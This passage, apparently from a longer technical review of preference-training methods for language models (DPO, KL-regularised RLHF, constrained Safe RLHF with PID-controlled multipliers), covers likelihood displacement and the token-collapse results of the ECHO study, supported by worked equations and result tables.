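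The biggest gap in these analyses is coherence. They describe how one update changes the probabilities of the text that follows a given context. They don't model an answer of several thousand tokens, in which each choice becomes part of the context for the next, or include a term for whether statements pages apart agree. They do make testable predictions. Displacement should be worse for pairs with similar hidden embeddings, and squeezing should be worse when the rejected responses are unlikely under the model.

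## Theory: optimising under a constraint

Following single updates shows which way a penalty pushes a model, but not where training would settle if it ran to completion. That depends on two kinds of constraint that developers place on training. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its reference in any direction. Some methods also set an explicit limit on the average harm of the model's answers, and adjust the weight of the harm penalty until the model meets that limit. In theory, the KL penalty leads to a solution that leaves unpenalised answers undisturbed, but adjusting the weight during training can make the run unstable in a new way.

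### Where the KL penalty leads

The best solution to the RLHF objective, which DPO builds on, is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, with *Z* as the normalising constant. To see why no other solution is better, write the objective for a single prompt as

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Expressing *r(y)* in terms of π*, as DPO does, and substituting it here gives

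$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

Take three answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third has a reward of −1, the others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The third answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, which leaves 0.027. The three numbers now add up to 0.827, and dividing by that total gives about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The penalised answer has lost most of its probability, but the odds between the other two are still 5 to 3. The same holds for any two answers *a* and *b*:

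$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, however heavily training penalises a third. The ideal solution therefore does no damage elsewhere, so any damage must come from one of three sources.

Optimisation can distort the odds between answers on the way to the final solution. A single gradient step of size 1 against the third answer raises the logits of the first two by 0.5 and 0.3, which moves the odds of the first against the second from 1.67 to 2.04. This squeezing effect is absent from the final solution. The KL penalty pulls the odds back as they drift, but a run that stops early keeps the distortion.

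The formula also assumes that training can set the distribution for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts.

The reward may also be wrong. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives the first answer 0.1 more than the second. The ideal odds in favour of the first answer become about 2 to 1 with β at 0.5, but about 20 to 1 with β at 0.04. A weak KL penalty therefore turns a small error in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

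Without a KL penalty, the best solution is no longer unique. Any distribution that never produces the third answer earns the maximum reward, whether it splits the probability between the other two 5 to 3 or 99 to 1. Which of these the model ends up with depends entirely on the path training takes.

### A price on harm

Standard RLHF combines everything raters care about into one number, the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm by training a reward model on judgements of which answer was more helpful and a cost model on judgements of which was more harmful. They also trained the cost model on safety labels, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

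Ideally no answer would ever have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. They maximise the expected reward $J_R(\theta)$ subject to

$$J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

where *c* is the cost and *d* is a number that the developer chooses to make the limit stricter or looser. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a problem with no separate constraint:

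$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier λ is what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a learned price of constraint violation. Training alternates between two updates. The model takes a step towards higher reward minus λ times cost, and then the multiplier moves in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\, J_C(\theta)\big)$$

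The Lagrange multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Dai and colleagues estimate this average from a moving window of recent answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the full objective, which also keeps the KL penalty.

For any fixed $\lambda$, the best solution is the one derived above with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. If the third answer in the example has a cost of 1, the others have a cost of 0, and all three have equal rewards, a multiplier of 1 reproduces the earlier result. If the developer will tolerate the third answer 5% of the time, a multiplier of 0.78 is enough. The odds between the two harmless answers are 5 to 3 in both cases, so a limit on harm is as benign as the KL penalty once the multiplier has settled.

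Dai and colleagues applied the method three times in succession to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Human raters judged 53% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse, and the moderate weights all did worse than the adjustable multiplier. These experiments used single-turn conversations, so they give no evidence about coherence over a long context.

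### Why the multiplier overshoots

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control engineering to explain what can go wrong. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which makes the update an integral controller. The correction therefore keeps growing for as long as the constraint is violated, even when the violation is already shrinking.

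A simplified version shows the effect. Let *g* be the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose that training for reward pushes *g* up at a rate of 1, and that each unit of the multiplier pushes it down at a rate of 1:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha g$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives $d^2g/dt^2 = -\alpha g$, the equation of a frictionless spring. With α at 0.01, the cost swings above and below its limit with a period of about 63 steps. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost, when the cost has fallen back to the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest just when it is no longer needed, and it makes the model too cautious. The multiplier then falls while the cost is below the limit, and the model becomes too permissive again.

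Real training has some friction. Stooke and colleagues write the dynamics of the parameters θ as

$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \alpha\, g(\theta)\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

where *f* is the negative of the reward objective and the dots are derivatives with respect to time. The matrix *A* holds the curvature of the two objectives and damps the swings if it is positive definite. A KL penalty adds curvature, so it should help here too, but nothing guarantees that it adds enough.

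Stooke and colleagues' remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique in industrial engineering. The proportional part makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. In the simplified equations this adds *k* times *dg/dt* to the multiplier's rate of change, and the spring acquires friction:

$$\frac{d^2g}{dt^2} + k\,\frac{dg}{dt} + \alpha g = 0$$

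With α at 0.01, a *k* of 0.2 is just enough to stop the oscillation. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so the penalty can grow before the cost crosses the limit, though Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may cause instability. They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, the traditional update made cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, a quarter-cycle apart as the theory predicts. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

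Taking discrete steps can make the problem worse. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the iterates spiral outwards in a frictionless problem where the model and the multiplier update simultaneously. Each step enlarges the swing by a factor of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where *s* combines the step size and the strength of the coupling. If *s* is 0.1, the swing grows by 0.5% per step and 2.7-fold over 200 steps. (If the two updates alternate, the swings in this idealised problem neither grow nor shrink.) The average of the iterates over the whole run may still approach the right answer, but the standard convergence theorems guarantee only that, which is of little use to a developer who releases the last model of the run. In a small example from the same paper, with two possible answers and β at 0.05,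 standard updates kept oscillating and never converged despite a KL penalty.

### Remedies for language models

The simplest remedy is to stop adjusting the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix λ and charge it only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, J_C(\theta)\big)$$

If all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, exceeding the limit can add at most $R_{\max}$ to the reward. The best solution therefore exceeds the limit by no more than $R_{\max}/\lambda$. With a maximum reward of 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes a λ of 100. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem guarantees less about their trained models than the title suggests. A penalty that switches on and off at the limit could also make training oscillate around it.

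Human raters preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF's in about 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. But Pandit and colleagues had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so the preference can't be credited to the fixed penalty, and the cost model may matter more. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked harmless answers as unsafe for containing words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". On a benchmark that mixed harmless but alarming-sounding prompts with truly harmful ones, it scored 0.07 out of 1, against 0.91 for their replacement and 0.89 for human judges. This is a clear case of the faulty reward described earlier, because even a perfectly stable optimiser would make good answers less likely if it used that cost model.

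Two other methods replace reinforcement learning with DPO. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) choose a multiplier λ, relabel the preference pairs according to reward minus λ times cost, and train on them with ordinary DPO. They then measure the resulting model's cost, adjust λ and repeat. Training the model close to its optimum before each change to λ removes much of the lag that causes oscillation, but takes more computation.

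The constrained models, trained from Llama-2-7B, had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58 with λ at 0.4, and 2.90 and −9.47 with λ at 1. Plain DPO had a higher average reward, 6.16, but an average cost of 12.45. The model with λ at 0.4 met the limit of zero on average, but the standard deviation of its costs was 16.7, so many individual answers were probably well over the limit. Later methods tighten the constraint for this reason. HC-RLHF, for example, replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

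In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first train one model on helpfulness with DPO. They then use its probabilities in place of a reward model while training a second model on pairs ranked by harm. After each round they estimate how harmful the second model's responses are and update the multiplier λ. They prove that both the shortfall in reward and the violation of the harm limit shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over *K* rounds, apart from errors caused by limited data. The proof assumes that some policy lies strictly within the limit, which is reasonable because a model could always refuse. It also treats the model as a table of probabilities instead of a network. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all *K* rounds, so λ can oscillate as long as the average over those rounds is good.

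Du and colleagues kept λ fixed in most of their experiments. The version that adjusted λ ran for only 20 steps, during which λ rose while the cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. This matches the first half of the pattern Stooke and colleagues describe, but the run was too short to show whether λ would rise and fall again. The results were also very sensitive to the limit. Loosening it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the helpfulness score from −9.96 to −4.26, which suggests that the outcome of such a short run may depend on small differences in when λ changes direction.

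Li, Ju and Shroff keep the adjustable multiplier but update it with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the violation at step *t*. This equals $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})$, the current violation plus its latest change, so their "optimistic" update amounts to adding Stooke and colleagues' proportional term. They also came closest to measuring the instability in a language model. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they deliberately chose large step sizes. Compared with the values Du and colleagues list for the final Safe RLHF model, the learning rate was about five times as large and the multiplier's step about twelve times as large. The standard method ended with degraded safety, while the optimistic one met the limit and kept a competitive reward.

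| Work | Tested on | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | Simulated robots | Cost and multiplier oscillated; PID control damped them |
| Dai and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | The multiplier shrank once the model met the limit |
| Pandit and colleagues | 7B model | No adjustable multiplier |
| Liu, Zheng and Sun | Llama-2-7B | Compared finished models at two multipliers |
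| Du and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | The multiplier rose and fell once in 20 steps |
| Li, Ju and Shroff | Alpaca-7B | Standard updates lost safety at deliberately large steps |

Sustained oscillation is well documented for simulated robots, but for language models it is mostly inferred from theory. Tests have only used models of about 7 billion parameters, and researchers provoked the one clear failure on purpose. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats constrained training as a special case of a broader minimax problem, in which the two sides can cycle instead of converging. Its own algorithm converged on a language-model safety task.

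An oscillating multiplier changes the model from one training step to the next, but the developer releases a single set of weights. Even severe oscillation would therefore not make a released model waver within a conversation. If the weights were saved at a bad point in the cycle, the model would be consistently too cautious or too permissive, which is a different fault from incoherence.

### What training does to beliefs that the reward ignores

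The 5-to-3 result describes an ideal solution. To find out whether trained networks reach it, and what happens inside them if they don't, researchers need a model whose correct internal state is known in advance. Li, Zheng and colleagues built such models in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (October 2026). They trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden states change over time and emit tokens with known probabilities. For any sequence, one can calculate the belief state, which is the correct probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The trained networks represented the belief state almost perfectly.

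In the main experiment, the hidden state consisted of a task variable and a nuisance variable. The tokens fell into classes of two, and post-training rewarded the model for naming either token in the class that matched the task variable. The nuisance variable had no effect on the reward, but the pretrained model used it to choose between the two correct tokens. If the KL-regularised optimum is a good guide, that preference should survive post-training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this prediction, because answers with equal rewards still get equal advantages.

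Li, Zheng and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to the nuisance information:

- Training erases it if a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) can no longer recover it.
- Training reroutes the decision around it if the probe still works but changing the nuisance variable has less effect on the model's choice.
- Training rescales it if the model still represents and uses it, but it accounts for less of the variation in the activations.

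The results below are fractions of the pretrained model's values. The first column covers the part of the nuisance information that helps predict the next token.

| Training | Recoverable | Effect on the decision | Share of variance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with β at 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | Rescaled |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 0.97 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 | Rerouted |
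| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 | Rerouted |

With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 or more, the odds between equally rewarded tokens stayed close to those of the reference model, as the theory predicts. Without the penalty, the small transformers collapsed each class onto one token, regardless of the preceding sequence. For GRPO, the behaviour switched at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. According to the study, early recipes for reasoning models used 0.04 and 0.001, while most current ones omit the KL term. The threshold may not carry over to larger models, but it falls within the range that developers use.

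SFT changed the model's decisions more than any form of preference training, although it penalises no output. The example answers came from a demonstrator who ignored the nuisance variable, and the model learned to ignore it too. In one comparison, SFT and reinforcement learning with β at 1 reached nearly the same reward, but the nuisance variable kept its full effect on the decision after reinforcement learning and only 15% of it after SFT. In these experiments, the KL penalty protected the model's other preferences, and whether training penalised any outputs mattered much less.

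Erasure was rare. It took 50,000 training steps with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, and it affected only the nuisance information that was useful for neither the reward nor predicting the next token.

Li, Zheng and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With the KL penalty, the odds between equally rewarded answers first moved away from the reference model's and then returned. This took under 1,000 steps with β at 0.3 or above, but up to 10,000 with β at 0.04, so a shorter run could end with distorted odds even though the ideal solution doesn't distort them. Without the penalty, the models' existing preferences grew ten to twenty times stronger on the log-odds scale. A tenfold increase would turn odds of 5 to 3 into about 165 to 1. Unlike the small transformers, the Qwen models kept using the nuisance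 information and exaggerated its effect. The researchers don't know why the two differ.

These results give the suppression hypothesis mixed support. Information can remain in a network after the model's decisions have stopped depending on it. But SFT produced this state most strongly, and the leftover information became harder to use. Li, Zheng and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained a new output layer on each for a task that needed the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps on the pretrained model and 233 to 432 after training with a KL penalty. After SFT, 2,000 steps were not enough. These tasks involve a single decision about synthetic sequences, so they can't show what a long conversation would bring back, but they give no sign of hidden information becoming stronger while the model isn't using it.

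## Experiments with preference pairs: falling likelihoods and collapsed text

In theory, a preference loss can improve while both answers in a pair become less likely. Experiments on language models show that this happens often. The harm ranges from none to a model that repeats one meaningless token. It depends on how similar the two answers are, which loss the developers use and how long they train.

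### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues started with a very simple form of preference training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate agreement or disagreement with a single token. After a short round of SFT, they trained three small models with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens, then repeated this with other prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

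| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the chosen answer, which is harmless. But when they meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to answers that meant the opposite of the chosen one.

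The step-by-step figures for OLMo-1B are less alarming than the table. In the runs trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by the fifth step, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, and at step 100 different spellings of "no" still held most of the probability. In the runs trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps, then fell back to finish 0.18 above its starting point. The switch to the opposite answer was temporary in this model, so its effect would depend on when a developer stopped training.

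### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried a task in which displacement could cause harm. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, and used 85% of them for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. Training made one pass over the pairs, with only about a dozen updates of 32 pairs each.

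Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

Both models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the chosen and the rejected answer were both refusals. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, and the probability of the chosen one fell too. Razin and colleagues checked this by training only on pairs of two refusals, and the refusal rate dropped as it had with the full dataset. Training on those pairs never penalised a harmful answer, so the suppression hypothesis can't explain the harmful answers that appeared afterwards, which became more likely because refusals lost probability.

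The researchers had chosen the largest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and a gentler run might have done less damage. They also tested three remedies:

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an added imitation term | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
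| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the least similar embeddings | −46 | −28 | Rose more than with the imitation term |
| DPO on answers from other models, labelled by people | +55 | +25 | Did not fall |

Filtering by the length-normalised CHES score kept only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Training on the filtered pairs still lowered the log-probability of the chosen refusals, by about three quarters as much as training on the full set for Gemma and over half as much for Llama. Yet the models refused more often, presumably because the lost probability went to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is therefore a poor measure of harm unless one also knows which responses became more likely.

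The squeezing theory predicts more damage when the rejected responses are unlikely under the model being trained. In this experiment, the model's own samples caused damage and answers from other models didn't, which fits the theory poorly. But each pair of answers from other models contained a refusal and a non-refusal, and training on those pairs used a learning rate five times lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers came from.

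The CHES score also predicted falling likelihoods on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 ranked answers from different models. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted these changes.

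*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs that others would discard, and changes how the model trains on them. In tests with Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, did better than two remedies that change only the loss.

### Weakening the penalty

Developers can also keep all the data and change the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's score by a factor *f*:

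$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - f\, r_l\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are DPO's usual scores for the chosen and the rejected response. If β is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 100, both scores are −10. In ordinary DPO, where *f* is 1, the difference is zero, so the shared fall does not change the loss. When *f* is 0.95, the difference is −0.5 and the loss rises. When *f* is 1.05, the difference is +0.5, so the model can reduce its loss by making both responses less likely.

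Accordingly, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text with *f* at 1.05. With *f* at 0.95, its perplexity on unseen chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so the model gave the tokens of these responses an average probability of about 22% after DPO-Shift and 5% after ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO nevertheless improved both models. On MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4o scored out of 10, Llama rose from 5.64 after SFT to 6.51 after DPO. The best setting of DPO-Shift, with *f* at 0.9, reached 6.74, but halving the penalty gave only 6.12. Qwen 2-7B scored 5.88 after SFT, 6.88 after DPO and 6.15 with half the penalty. In both models, a strong penalty on the rejected response helped produce better answers, even though DPO made the chosen responses less likely.

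*Gradient-Gated DPO* compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, using 5,000 human preference pairs. Its own method weakens the penalty on a rejected response only once that response has become very unlikely. The penalty has nearly full strength when the response's average token probability is 0.2, half strength at 0.1, and under 1% of its strength near zero. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

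| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 to +8.9 | +1.2 to +1.3 | −1.4 to −3.9 |

IPO and Cal-DPO train towards a fixed target instead of an ever-growing margin. DPO-Shift, which had worked on the larger models, hardly helped here, and longer SFT beforehand didn't help either. The methods with the largest margins did the most damage to responses unrelated to the pair.

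*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* measured how DPO changes the probability of individual tokens in a response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response typically lost about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. To counter this, the paper proposes N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, after adjusting for length. N-DPO raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of answers, by more than 20% in relative terms, and its scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%.

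Plain DPO can reduce small models' reasoning ability, but a modified version can improve it. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 36.3% before SFT, 44.3% after SFT and 35.4% after DPO. Combining DPO with continued imitation of good answers and a limit on the rejected response's gradient raised the score to 49.3%. LLaMA-3.2-1B fell only from 50.5% to 49.6% under DPO, and reached 54.4% with the combined method.

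### Near-perfect ranking and unreadable text

In all these experiments except the DPO-Shift run with *f* above 1, the models still wrote recognisable text. *ECHO* (October 2026) gives the fullest account so far of how preference training can stop a model from doing so.

Most of the runs used a per-token ranking loss, which trains the model to put several responses in the right order, scoring each by its average log-probability per token. The main dataset held 5,383 lists of four answers to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. The researchers mostly trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

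After training, Llama-2-7B gave the best answer the highest score on 99.5% of 600 lists it hadn't been trained on. But within 504 training steps, the rejected responses' tokens and other likely tokens had lost probability, and 89% of what they lost had gone to a single token, "textt", to which the base model had given an extremely low probability. 96% of samples from the trained model degenerated, almost all of them into repetitions of "textt".

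They repeated the experiment with 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original amount of training. Twelve of those settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B didn't meet the criterion for collapse, but the researchers trained them for only three times the original amount. The clearest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which stayed almost as fluent as before even though its rejected responses had become far less likely.

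Llama-2-7B also collapsed when training adjusted all its weights, so adapters weren't the cause. The researchers had predicted in writing that this would happen between steps 200 and 300, and the model collapsed at step 250.

### The shared offset

The explanation lies in the hidden state **h** (the hidden embedding that determines the logits). *ECHO* compares this vector before and after training at every position *t* of a response and takes the average change:

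$$\bar{b} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

The average $\bar b$ is the common-mode offset, and what remains at each position is the residual. The offset was large and pointed in nearly the same direction for every prompt. If training had changed each word in its own way, the offset would have been small and would have differed from response to response. In six runs, the median cosine between a single response's offset and the overall mean was above 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The offsets of chosen and rejected responses were also closely aligned, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996.

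A made-up example shows why a ranking loss hardly changes under such a shift. Suppose that at every position the base model's most likely token has a logit of 20 and nearly all the probability, while a stray token has a logit of 0. Adding 30 to the stray token's logit gives it nearly all the probability instead and lowers the log-probability of every other token by about 10. A chosen and a rejected response therefore each lose about 10 nats (units of natural-log probability) per token, and the difference between them stays the same.

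The real models came close to this. In the driving run with Llama-2, adding the learned offset to the base model lowered the average score of the chosen responses by 65.1 nats per token and that of the rejected ones by 65.2. Across four collapsing runs, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats but changed the margin in an average list by only 0.2 to 2.7. Raising the probability of a stray token is an effective way to make rejected responses less likely, and the loss does little to stop this from making the chosen ones less likely too.

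The offset has no visible effect on the model's output until the stray token overtakes the favourite. In the example, a gain of 10 would leave the stray token far behind, and the model would write normally. A gain of 30 would let the stray token take over. *ECHO* calls the ratio of gain to gap the dose, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. In 510 snapshots of ten collapsing models, the stray token never led at more than half of positions while the median dose was below 1. The change was quick, usually taking 100 to 300 steps.

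Tokens with unusually long vectors in the output layer gain most from an offset, and many of these are rare fragments that the base model hardly learned. Most of the tokens that took over in the driving runs never appeared in the training text. This also counts against the suppression hypothesis, since training had not pushed down the output that took over. On UltraFeedback, however, Llama-2 collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary word fragment, so rare tokens make the failure easier but aren't necessary for it.

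### Keeping, hiding, adding and removing the offset

A large offset might only accompany the collapse. *ECHO* tests whether it is the cause in four ways:

- **Keeping it.** The researchers added only the offset to the base model's hidden states, without the residual. The stray token came out on top at nearly every position. Adding only the residual rarely had this effect.
- **Hiding it.** They subtracted the offset from the hidden states before computing the ranking loss on the rejected responses, a step they call centring. A larger offset could then no longer reduce the loss by lowering those responses. Llama-2 kept most of the offset's length, but it no longer pointed at any one token and the model didn't collapse.
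- **Adding it.** They inserted the offset into a base model that had received no preference training. The stray token took over on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.
- **Removing it.** They subtracted half of the offset's contribution to the logits from a collapsed model. The share of degenerate samples on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

Together these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse in Llama-2. The last test also suggests that the collapsed model keeps its ability to write, since subtracting one fixed set of numbers from the logits restores normal text. The recovered model still hadn't learned the answer format that training was meant to teach. Cancelling only the stray token's logit was less effective, leaving 22% of the samples degenerate, because another token favoured by the same offset replaced it.

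Training Llama-2 on the same driving data purely by imitation also produced an offset, more than half as long as the one in the collapsing run. It raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, so the text didn't collapse. Offsets are a common side effect of fine-tuning, but the ranking loss made the offset dangerous by pointing it at a single token.

### How hard each loss pushes

The per-token loss is an extreme case, and most developers use a gentler one. *ECHO* compares losses by their demand, the margin per token at which the loss has almost stopped pushing the two responses apart. *ECHO* sets that point at a scaled margin of 5, where the gradient's weight is about 1% of its starting value.

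The per-token loss requires a margin of 5/β. With β at 0.12, that is about 42 nats per token, more than the typical gap between a stray token and the model's most likely one. DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole response, so the margin is spread across all its tokens. For a response of 182 tokens, the average in the researchers' data, and β at 0.1, DPO requires 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. SimPO, a popular variant that averages over tokens and uses no reference model, falls between the two. With β at 2.5 and an added target margin of 1, it requires (5 + 1)/2.5 = 2.4 nats per token.

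The next table shows results on UltraFeedback pairs after the usual amount of training and after three times as much. Wins are the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

| Loss and starting model | Demand | Degenerate samples | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss with a reference model, Llama-2-7B | 42 | 99%, then 99% | 26%, then 17% |
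| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 0.7%, then 80% | 10%, then 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 30%, then 86% | 13%, then 3% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 1.3%, then 0% | 63%, then 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 3%, then 1% | 68%, then 66% |

The SimPO runs in the table trained all the model's weights, while the other runs trained adapters. DPO never came near collapse, and it improved Llama-2. Its stability didn't come from its reference model, because training with the per-token loss led to collapse even with a reference model.

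SimPO damaged the base models in a second way. After the usual amount of training, most of Llama-2's samples were strings of unrelated words with few repetitions, so the usual repetition tests miss the failure. The offset alone didn't reproduce it, so *ECHO* leaves it partly unexplained. SimPO is intended for models that have already been through SFT, and it did help at first when training started from its inventors' own SFT checkpoint. Tripling the training reversed the benefit. The longer run made nine passes over the pairs and processed more than twice as many examples as the official recipe, so the reversal looks like the result of excessive training rather than a flaw in the published recipe.

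Low demand plausibly explains some of DPO's safety, but it can't explain all of it. *ECHO* also tested DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which by the same formula implies a demand of about 92 nats, and the dose never passed 1. SimPO's demand was far below the typical gap of 17.5 nats, yet its dose passed 1 after long training on both base models. How a loss adds up its tokens and how long training lasts must also matter.

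### Better ranking, worse answers

A developer who chose models by the usual training measures would have picked the wrong ones. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, those that ranked unseen UltraFeedback pairs more accurately tended to produce answers that a reward model preferred less often to the base model's. The correlation was −0.78, and −0.79 with a second reward model. SimPO with three times the usual training had the highest ranking accuracy, at 76%, but its answers were preferred in only 7% of comparisons. DPO ranked 63% of pairs correctly, and its answers were preferred in about two thirds of comparisons.

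The 17 runs are not a random sample of preference training, because they include many variants of losses that the researchers knew to be destructive. Much of the correlation reflects the contrast between those losses and the mild ones. Within DPO alone, accuracy barely varied. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that good ranking doesn't guarantee good writing. The share of released probability that stayed on the base model's ten most likely tokens was a better guide to quality, correlating with wins at +0.74 and +0.87 under the two reward models.

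### Which remedies prevented collapse

*ECHO* also applied existing remedies to the per-token loss. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The table shows how much of the released probability ended up on one token for Llama-2-7B on the driving lists, after three times the usual training.

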